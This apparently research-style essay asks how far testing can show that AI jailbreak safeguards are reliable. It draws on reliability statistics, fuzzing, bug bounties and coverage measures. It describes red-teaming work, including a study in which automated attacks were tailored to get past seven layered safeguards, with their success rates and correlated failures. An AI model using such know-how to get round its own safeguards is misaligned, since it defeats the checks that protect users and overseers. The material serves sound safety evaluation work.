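In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a claim that a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten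 copies.

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing. They predict a program's reliability after the last fix from the failures recorded as testers found and removed its bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first bug was removed to under 0.08 percent after the sixth. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

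Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Jailbreaks may follow a similar pattern if testers find the easy ones first.

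Littlewood and Strigini consider evidence besides testing, including models of how the system's parts fit together and arguments from good engineering practice. They conclude that combining this evidence with testing can support stronger claims, but not a claim that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Assessors may also use a record of successful operation elsewhere or a detailed analysis of the code. Developers of AI safeguards have less of this evidence, because nobody can yet prove by analysis that a large language model will never produce a given kind of output.

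Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the older papers, because Butler and Finelli's objection concerns failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour, whereas testing can check Sizewell B's targets.

Butler and Finelli also note that even very strict targets become testable if demands are rare and testers can run them quickly. A system with one input a month and a test time of a tenth of a second per input would need only 16 days of testing for the aircraft target. Developers can also send prompts to a safeguard quickly and in parallel, so running the tests is seldom their main constraint. But Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. A developer who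 wants to test a safeguard with millions of attempts therefore also needs a grader that can reliably judge millions of outputs.

### Assuming the worst about the prior

Bayesian assessors can combine test results with other evidence by expressing that evidence as a prior. Few could defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate, however, and the contrast agent example in the previous section showed how much the choice of prior matters. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support after the tests.

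In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75 percent confident before testing that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The claim to be established is weaker, that it is below 1 in 10,000. The worst prior for a clean test puts the whole 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, because any lower failure rate would make the clean result more likely and so gain more credit from it. It puts the other 25 percent at the 1 in 10,000 limit, where a system that misses the target has the best chance of passing. After n failure-free demands, the odds that the system meets the target are at least

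3 × [(1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001)]^n

where 3 is the prior odds of 75 to 25. The expression in brackets is a likelihood ratio like Kaur's, except that the method chooses the two failure rates to be as unfavourable as the stated beliefs allow.

Reaching 99 percent confidence takes about 38,800 demands. An assessor who started at 50 percent would need about 51,100, and one who started at 10 percent about 75,500. The formula without a prior requires 46,050, so using a prior reduces the testing needed when the belief is well supported but increases it when the belief is weak.

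Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare conservative Bayesian inference with an ordinary Bayesian calculation. They calculate how many failure-free demands would justify a 99 percent chance that the software handles the next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 are needed. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability and assume the worst case within each range. The number needed rises to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the ranges are divided.

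This roughly tenfold increase is partly due to the choice of example. A uniform prior gives failure rates below 1 in 10,000 only a 0.01 percent chance, so the assessor starts out almost certain that the software fails more often than that. Specifying more ranges brings the conservative answer closer to the ordinary one.

### When the tests are correlated

These budgets all assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand and the probability that one failure is followed by another. At one extreme, every test in a series has the same outcome, so a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure has a 99.99 percent chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains.

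Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave a 5 percent probability to positive correlation between test outcomes. As failure-free tests accumulated, these assessors' worst-case confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000 rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. This happens because even a very good system would be expected to fail eventually in a long enough series of independent tests, whereas a bad system whose tests all share one outcome could pass them all. A very long run without failures therefore favours the second explanation.

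Such correlation could arise if the test cases were all too easy or if the checking procedure missed failures. In red-teaming, the testers might all fail to think of the same attack, or the grader might miss harmful outputs. The calculation gives only the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs, so it does not imply that clean tests make a system more likely to be bad. It does imply that more tests of the same kind cannot settle a doubt about the tests themselves, though a positive control can help.

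Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults, since a faultless system would also pass every test. If an assessor assigns a 70 percent probability to the software having no faults and 5 percent to positive correlation, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93 percent. This exception may suit a simple shutdown system, but it is of little use to an AI developer that concedes, as Anthropic does, that full robustness is probably impossible.

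In some scenarios, a test record with a few failures eventually supports more confidence than one with no failures, because a failure among successes rules out the possibility that every test had the same outcome.

### Whether earlier successes count after a patch

When a demonstration test produces a failure, engineers usually find the fault, fix it and start again. A strict rule would discard the old record and require another 4,602 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997, as Salako and Muhammad recount, that it is more conservative to keep the earlier successes and the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference to reliability.

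Under a uniform prior, one failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. The test would have ended after 4,602 demands without a failure, so the failure must have occurred by then, and at least 4,627 demands remain. If it occurred on the 1,000th demand, 8,229 remain. The earlier successes count toward the total, but counting the failure more than cancels out their benefit. With the worst-case priors from the three ranges, the total after one failure is between 52,320 and 62,567. Under some sets of beliefs, no number of later successes is enough.

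Assuming that a fix brought no improvement is cautious only if the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this could make the software. They believe the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

Suppose the developer in the poison example records 4,000 independent failed attacks before one succeeds, and then patches the safeguard. Restarting the count would require 4,602 more failed attacks, and Littlewood and Wright's rule would require 5,228. Each further jailbreak adds about 4,630 to the total. If testers keep finding one every 3,000 attempts, the developer gets further from the target with every patch, even if each patch completely blocks the reported technique.

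The rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks that outsiders report. These reports seldom include a count of all the earlier attempts that failed, so the developer does not know how many times the safeguard worked before it was bypassed. Retraining a classifier can also change its decision on any input, so earlier successes are weaker evidence about the new version.

The no-improvement assumption can also be too pessimistic, since a good patch may block a whole family of attacks. To claim that improvement, the developer would need to run new attempts against the patched version, using more than the reported technique.

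### Layers that fail together

Safety engineers often use more than one protection system, as at Sizewell B, and AI developers layer their safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01 percent. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 this comes to 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.3 percent. That is 31 times the figure for independent filters. The second filter is still useful, since it catches about 70 percent of what the first misses.

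In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of the same software fail independently, as programmers had hoped. They ran 27 such versions of one program on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could establish independence for ultra-reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

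*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) studied the same question for jailbreak defences. The researchers placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The strongest was a separate classifier that judged both prompts and answers. The others included two text filters and two probes that read the model's internal activity. The researchers gave an automated attack the identity of each safeguard and used it to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests past that safeguard. They repeated the exercise three times. A language model graded the outputs, and a second graded those the first declined to score.

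Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests. It succeeded on 3 percent against the classifier and on 65 to 75 percent against each of the other six safeguards. Requests that got past one of those six tended to get past the others too, with pairwise correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests are easier to get answered than others even without a safeguard, and two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded that figure, by at most 0.026, which is well within the study's margin of error, so the correlations don't show that the safeguards share blind spots.

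These correlations cannot go straight into the formula above, because the attack had tailored its prompts to each safeguard and the formula requires both filters to receive the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran a shared set of 800 prompts through every safeguard. Two of the safeguards correlated perfectly, but only because neither blocked anything.

They also attacked the safeguards in combination. If the six weaker ones had failed independently, about 14 percent of requests would have beaten all six, based on multiplying the attack's success rates against each. In fact, 47 percent of requests had beaten all six separately. When the attack faced all six at once, it succeeded on 57 percent, only slightly below its rate against the best of the six alone. Adding the classifier cut the rate to 2.3 percent, too close to the 3 percent against the classifier alone to show that the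 other layers helped. The full combination also refused 83 percent of matched harmless prompts, compared with 26 percent for the classifier alone.

The classifier's result depended on the attack. A different automated attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier on 19 percent of requests. On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the first attack never got past all seven safeguards in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no success found within the search budget, not as a failure rate of zero.

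Both models are small and date from 2023, and the study tested only single-turn attacks, so its percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Its more general lesson is that developers should attack the assembled system instead of calculating its strength from the parts. Measuring how strongly safeguards' failures are correlated is also difficult when the safeguards are strong, because there are few failures to compare, but it may still be possible. If a developer ran two filters that each miss 1 percent of attack prompts on the same 3,000 prompts, the expected number missed by both would be 0.3 if their failures were independent and about nine if the correlation were 0.3. The developer would have to record the second filter's decision even when the first had already blocked the prompt.

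### When an attacker chooses the demands

The demands on a reactor's protection system come from equipment faults and operating conditions, which do not change in response to the system's weaknesses, but attackers can choose each prompt after seeing how the last one failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed identify this difference as the limit of the comparison with reliability engineering. Models of redundant components assume a fixed distribution of demands, even if it is unknown, whereas an attacker can change the distribution to exploit any weakness the layers of safeguards share.

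A change in the mix of attacks can greatly change the probability of failure on demand, even when the safeguard itself stays the same. Suppose that a safeguard fails only against one technique, which always works, and that 1 in 10,000 attacks uses it. The probability of failure on demand is then 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for level 4. Someone posts the technique online, and within a week 1 in 10 attacks uses it. The probability of failure is now 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. A demonstration test based on the earlier mix of attacks, though accurate when the developer ran it, would now greatly underestimate the probability of failure.

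A bound can still hold if the developer limits the claim to a frozen version and a defined population of attackers with stated skills, time and access. The developer would draw attackers at random from that population, keep them from sharing ideas, and count each attacker's whole campaign as one demand, so that attackers can adapt during a campaign. To claim with 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attackers would succeed, the developer would need to test 4,603 attackers and have all of them fail. To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 would succeed, the developer would need 299 attackers, again with no successes.

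Anthropic's two-month bounty shows what a campaign of realistic size could support. None of its 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If they had been a random, independent sample from a defined population, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be 1.6 percent per attacker, so as many as 16 of 1,000 similar attackers might be expected to succeed. However, the participants were volunteers, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real attackers. The bound would also apply only to the version they tested, and only until someone published a jailbreak that worked on it.

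## How software security testing searches for flaws and decides when to stop

Software security testers have to consider attackers who choose their inputs, which reliability engineering leaves out. They search for flaws, fix what they find and eventually stop, mostly without trying to measure how often the software fails in use. It is hard to draw a conclusion about reliability from such a search, but the flaws it finds give some information about the ones it missed.

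### Penetration tests, bug bounties and fuzzing

In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to break into its own systems. The two sides agree on what the testers may attack and for how many days, and the testers follow whatever looks promising within those limits. A bug bounty is an open offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to the software under test, and a monitoring tool records any that cause a crash or a memory error. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had been fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

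These methods, like red-teaming, do not sample randomly from ordinary use. Penetration testers start with the parts they expect from experience to be weak, and bounty hunters look where they expect to earn the most for their time. A fuzzer often alters a valid file at random points, which produces inputs that hardly any user would send. Many fuzzers also keep each input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it. Böhme (2018) notes in *STADS* that a fuzzer could instead draw its inputs from the operational profile, but this would make it better at finding the bugs that customers encounter, not the ones that attackers look for.

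The methods also differ in what they count. A fuzzer counts every input, while penetration testers usually report days of work. The organiser of a software bounty may see only the successful reports, and so have no record of someone who tries for a month and gives up. An AI developer running a bounty can also record failed attempts, because they pass through its own servers.

### What surviving an attack can prove

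A system that passes all these tests may be secure, or the testers may have missed a flaw. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security means that certain things will never happen.

Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a system is insecure. Herley had used a six-character password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who predicts that a thief will guess such a password can always say that it just hasn't happened yet. Claims that a security measure is necessary can't be refuted either. To refute "no AI system is secure without an output classifier", one would have to show that a system without one is secure, and nobody can observe that. Herley argues that security measures therefore accumulate, because a new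 attack can justify adding one but no evidence can justify dropping one.

Even after a safeguard has survived attack, a new attack could still refute the developer's claim that it is sufficient, but nothing can refute a critic's claim that somebody will break it eventually. Herley, following the philosopher Karl Popper, regards this as a weakness in the critic's claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) also draws on Popper and proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as he thought scientific theories must.

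Naming the attackers and setting a limit removes part of the difficulty. "None of these 50 testers will get the poison instructions from this version within 60 attempts" is a claim that can be checked against the log, provided the grading is right. But it covers only those testers, so the developer has to make assumptions about anyone else. If the developer wrongly assumes that outsiders cannot do something, such as read a classifier's internal scores, a successful attack may reveal the mistake. No observation will reveal the opposite mistake, so a developer who overestimates attackers may go on blocking harmless requests for no benefit.

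The description of the attacker also has to be precise. Herley points out that "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is such an elastic condition that nobody can convincingly argue it has been met. A claim that a safeguard stops "unsophisticated" attackers has the opposite problem, because the developer can call any attacker who succeeds sophisticated.

Herley's argument depends on people recognising a bad outcome when it occurs. That is reasonable to assume for an emptied bank account but less so for a chatbot, because a user who has obtained instructions for making a poison has no reason to tell anyone.

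Claims that a measure improves security without making it complete are also hard to test. Lifeboats help passengers only when a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on ships with and without them don't show that lifeboats are useless. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. AI developers can create those conditions by running the same attack with and without a filter, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did when they added a classifier to six weaker safeguards.

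### Estimating what a search has missed

Testers may be unable to prove that a program has no flaws, but they can estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists do this when they survey rainforest insects, using statistical methods to estimate how much their sample leaves out, since they know they have not caught every species. Böhme applies these methods to software testing, treating each test input as a captured insect and the kind of behaviour it causes in the program as its species.

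The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, by the account of his colleague I. J. Good. It gives the chance that the next capture will belong to a species nobody has seen yet:

U = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the total number of captures. To see why this works, pick any capture from the collection and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a new discovery only if the collection held no other member of its species, which is true of f₁ captures out of n. The next capture should have about the same chance of being a discovery.

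Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts against a safeguard and sorts the successful ones by type of bypass, and five types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. This differs from the attack success rate. If one familiar jailbreak had also worked 300 times, the success rate would be 3.05 percent, but the estimated chance of seeing a new type would still be 0.05 percent. The estimate is rough, since luck could easily have produced two or nine types that appeared once instead of five.

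The estimate depends on how the red team sorts its findings. If a reviewer decides that the five singletons are one trick in five wordings, they become a single type seen five times, and both f₁ and the estimate fall to zero. Böhme's fuzzing doesn't require this judgment because software assigns every input to a species automatically. His method also requires the same input always to produce the same species. A language model's random word choices break this requirement, unless the tester treats them as part of the input, as Böhme suggests for other programs that behave unpredictably.

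If no attempt has succeeded, there are no bypasses to count, and an estimate based on bypass types alone is zero. Böhme avoids this problem by counting the different paths that inputs take through the program's code, whether or not they cause a crash. His main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. The table shows his figures for the first day.

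| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Since no input had crashed the program, any input that did would belong to a species not yet seen. Böhme therefore treats the chance that the next input belongs to a new species as an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a flaw.

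Applied to the same record, the rule of three gives a bound of about 5 in 100 million (3 divided by 63.6 million), roughly 150 times smaller than Böhme's figure. This smaller bound would be more useful if the fuzzer drew all its inputs from a fixed distribution. But AFL uses each new path as a starting point for reaching code it could not reach before, so the chance of hitting a particular bug can rise during the campaign. A steady supply of new paths suggests that it may still rise.

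The last estimate in the table also uses f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice, and puts the number of paths still missing at roughly f₁² / 2f₂. After 12 hours f₂ was 70, so the formula gives about 1,430 missing paths beyond the 4,944 already found. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate of the total was about 18 percent too high, but close enough for the tester to conclude that it was too early to stop.

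All these estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme compares the problem to a net that lets through any animal smaller than its mesh. A red team that writes only in English may get a good estimate of how many English bypasses it has missed, but the estimate will not include bypasses that require another language.

### Errors in both directions

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each species keeps the same chance of turning up throughout the search. Böhme initially thought that adaptive fuzzers did not violate this assumption badly. He ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates grew less biased and more precise as each campaign continued. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially understate the risk when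 the search adapts. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. They propose new estimators that account for the adaptation. Human red-teamers probably adapt more than a fuzzer does, so a reassuring estimate from their logs deserves at least as much suspicion.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an error that overstates the risk. A single input can run through many pieces of code, so if each piece counts as a species, it can add hundreds of singletons at once. In a hypothetical example, four pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 99 runs. The hundredth run takes a long new route through the code, raising the number of singletons to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives an estimated probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability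 cannot exceed 1.

Their method instead counts the runs that contain at least one singleton. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted a seventh as much time. A red team could apply the same correction by counting a conversation that reveals ten related weaknesses as one discovery.

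### Whether flaws run out

People usually justify searching for flaws by saying that each one the developer fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). His data on software vulnerabilities could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stays constant over long periods. The rate may still fall, but he found no clear sign of the improvement that so much effort should have produced.

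Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for that sign in 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system, covering 7.5 years. They separated old code from new because a program that keeps growing can gain flaws as fast as its developers remove them. Sixty-one percent of the lines in the latest version dated from before the first version studied and had not changed since. Sixty-two percent of the vulnerabilities reported during the study were already present in that first version. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that these old vulnerabilities were being reported less often over time.

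However, the decline was slow. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set, but later added a note that depletion began later and was slower than he had predicted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable, although today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code.

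The number of flaws reported or fixed also depends on how many people are working on them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes might therefore mean that fewer people were working on them, though fewer people may have been needed.

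The OpenBSD result is only partly encouraging for AI developers because it concerns code that stayed the same for years while people searched it. AI developers often replace a model or retrain a classifier within months, and the new version may contain flaws that nobody has had time to look for. Even a fixed system may have effectively endless flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses whether software vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, which roughly means that there is always another one nearby. Jailbreaks may be closer to dense than ordinary bugs are, because a patch that blocks one wording can leave many similar wordings unblocked.

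### The rising cost of each new discovery

Böhme and Falk measured how much extra effort it takes to find more flaws. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One of their test sets, from Google, contained 25 programs with at least one known vulnerability each, and they ran each campaign on it 20 times. They simulated more machines by dividing the recorded times, so a discovery after eight minutes on one machine counted as taking one minute on eight. This assumes the machines cooperate perfectly, which makes the results optimistic.

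Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. In the Google test set, a straight line relating new vulnerabilities to the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation. Extra machines helped much more with finding the same vulnerabilities again. With 512 machines, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to find what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

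This is again because the easiest flaws turn up first, so each doubling of effort uncovers only a few harder ones. If a red-team campaign followed this pattern and found one new bypass each time its total attempts doubled, then after 3,000 attempts it would need another 3,000 to find the next bypass. To find five more, including that one, it would need 96,000 attempts in total.

Böhme and Falk illustrate what this means for defence with a hypothetical case. Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and stops finding new bugs. It then runs the same fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most about five new bugs in a month. A developer that has searched hard and fixed what it found therefore has a large advantage over an attacker who searches in the same way. The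 developer loses this advantage for flaws it found but did not fix, and may never have had it against an attacker who uses a different method.

The pattern also has exceptions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight machines did. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the campaign. Böhme and Falk extended that campaign to three months and found two separate phases of growth, so extrapolating from the first phase would have given a wrong forecast of the second.

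### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a deadline. A penetration test ends when the agreed days run out, and Anthropic's bounty ended after two months. Fixing the deadline in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the results, but the deadline is unrelated to how many flaws remain undiscovered.

A budget rule compares the cost of more testing with the cost of the harm it might prevent. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of running the fuzzer and handling the bugs it finds with the cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have caught. This works reasonably well when the main damage is the cost of issuing a patch. It is harder to apply to a safeguard against chemical weapons, where most of the damage would fall on people other than the developer and nobody can price it reliably.

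Testers can also stop when discoveries become rare. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of ending a campaign when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery is a poor substitute for the rate of discovery. Twelve hours into Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had found one only 31 seconds earlier, although the estimated rate of discovery had fallen almost tenfold in between.

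Testing until there is a clean run can mislead anyone who sees only the end of the campaign. Suppose that a safeguard fails on one attempt in 1,000, and that its developer patches only the exact prompt each time, which leaves the failure rate practically unchanged. If the developer keeps testing until the safeguard has withstood 3,000 attempts in a row, this will take about 19,000 attempts on average, including about 19 successful attacks. Applying the rule of three to the final run would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the calculation is invalid because the developer was certain to get such a run eventually. Counting the whole campaign would give a more accurate figure.

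Even an accurately measured fall in discoveries can have several causes. There may be fewer flaws left, as in OpenBSD's old code. The testers may be tired, or may have moved to a bounty that pays better. Measuring discoveries per attempt instead of per week corrects for people leaving, but not for those who stay but put less effort into each attempt. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* also reports evidence that teams find bugs more effectively when they search broadly before going deep, so a team that spends weeks on one difficult target may find few bugs for that reason alone.

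The method may also have found everything it can. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, however long it runs. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* says that continuous automated analysis of the same software has kept producing new findings over a decade, and that improved tools expose flaws nobody could find before. AISLE is a security company with an interest in this conclusion, but its point about new tools is consistent with the point about reach in *Reachable Coverage*.

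Before ending a red-team campaign, a developer can try to find out why testers are finding fewer new bypasses. If new people using a different method attack the same version and quickly find new bypasses, flaws remained despite the decline. The developer can also secretly plant a weakness late in the campaign, similar to ones the original testers found in their first week. If those testers miss it, fatigue is a likely reason for the decline. If they find it promptly, they are probably still alert, but there may be weaknesses that their method cannot reach.

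## How test coverage is measured

When a red team stops finding bypasses, it helps to know how thoroughly the team has searched. Testers measure this as coverage, the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, the set is usually the program's own code, which a tool can count automatically. For an AI safeguard, testers have to define the set themselves, and the coverage figure doesn't reflect anything they left out.

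### Counting code

Suppose the developer in the poison example adds a simple filter to its chatbot:

```
answer = write_answer(request)
if risk_score > 0.8 or (names_poison and asks_method):
    answer = "I can't help with that."
return answer
```

The filter replaces the answer if another program scored the request's risk above 0.8, or if the request names a poison and asks how to make it.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. One request with a high risk score runs all four lines, so a single test reaches 100 percent coverage. That test would not reveal a fault that made the filter block everything. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires a second test in which the filter lets the answer through, which would expose the fault.

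Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter. It requires tests showing that each of the three conditions in the decision after "if" can change the outcome while the other two stay the same, and four tests are enough to do this.

| Test | Risk score above 0.8 | Names a poison | Asks for a method | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Block |
| B | No | No | Yes | Allow |
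| C | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Block |

Tests A and B differ only in whether the request names a poison, A and C only in whether it asks for a method, and B and D only in the risk score. Trying every combination of these three conditions would take eight tests, and a decision with n conditions would take 2^n tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical aircraft software.

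If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both branch tests could still pass, but test C would fail because the filter would block someone who had only named a poison. The four tests could all miss a wrong threshold. If the threshold should have been 0.6, tests with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would still give the right results, but a request that scored 0.7 could get through. Tests can therefore reach full coverage without trying the values on which the code fails.

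### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They assembled 31,000 suites, or sets of tests, by drawing at random from the tests that each program's developers had written. The suites had fixed sizes, from 3 tests to 3,000. A tool made thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and the researchers counted how many each suite detected.

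Across test suites of all sizes, coverage correlated strongly with fault detection, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. Part of this correlation came from size, since larger suites tend to have higher coverage and detect more faults simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, and typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful. Stricter types of coverage predicted fault detection little better than statement coverage did.

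Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage can help find thinly tested parts of a program, but that a high level of coverage does not show that a suite is good. Their suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship between coverage and fault detection. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compares suites across many open-source projects and finds that statement coverage is the best predictor of fault detection. Both results can be true, because coverage may help distinguish a well-tested project from a neglected one without showing which of two equally large suites for the same program is better.

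The researchers also measured depth, which they defined as the share of faults a suite detected in the code it ran. For HSQLDB, a database program, suites with higher coverage did slightly worse on this measure because they ran a lot of code without catching the faults in it. A red team would have a similar problem if it tried every known technique once in every language and never pursued any of them further.

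### A grid of attacks

Red teams measure coverage by type of attack rather than by how much code the tests run. A language model does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, with different numbers, so a single prompt can run nearly all the code whether the model refuses or complies. Attacks vary by the harm sought, the technique, the language, the medium (such as text or images), and the length of the conversation. These factors form a grid, and each combination of values is a cell.

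A grid of ten harms, 60 techniques, 20 languages and three media has 36,000 cells. A campaign of 3,000 attempts, each in a different cell, would leave 33,000 cells untested. To show with 95 percent confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 independent attempts with no successes. Doing this for every cell would take about 10.8 million attempts, or about 125 days for a script sending one prompt per second. Dividing conversations into three lengths would triple the number of attempts.

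Testing each of the 36,000 cells 299 times is still not enough to support a claim about every cell at once. If the safeguard failed 1 percent of the time in every cell, about 1,800 cells would still show no failures in 299 attempts by chance. Being 95 percent confident that no cell has a failure rate of 1 percent or more would take about 1,342 attempts per cell without a failure, or about 48 million in all.

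Actual benchmarks cover far less. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an association that develops industry standards for measuring AI systems. The benchmark applies publicly known jailbreaks to requests from a range of hazard categories, in text alone and in text with an image. Its main result is the "resilience gap", the share of responses that are safe without jailbreaks minus the share that are safe with them. The text prompts come from an existing safety benchmark that uses single-turn conversations in English, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully capture manipulation over several turns or differences between languages. A benchmark with one language and two media could reach at most one cell in 30 of the grid above.

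Readers also need the starting score, which the benchmark reports, to interpret the resilience gap, because a model that gives unsafe answers half the time, with or without a jailbreak, has a gap of zero.

Testers who fill every cell would still miss attacks that nobody had thought to include. Each new technique adds 600 empty cells to the example grid. Attempts within a cell also vary in quality, since one tester may write 299 versions of a clumsy prompt where another would find a wording that works. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a way to estimate the probability that tests meeting every coverage goal will detect a given software fault. A developer could do something similar for a safeguard by planting weaknesses in it and counting how many testers find in a full pass over the grid.

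### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Software with many settings has the same problem, so testers often test combinations of only a few factors at a time. Combinatorial coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests include. Pairwise testing requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor.

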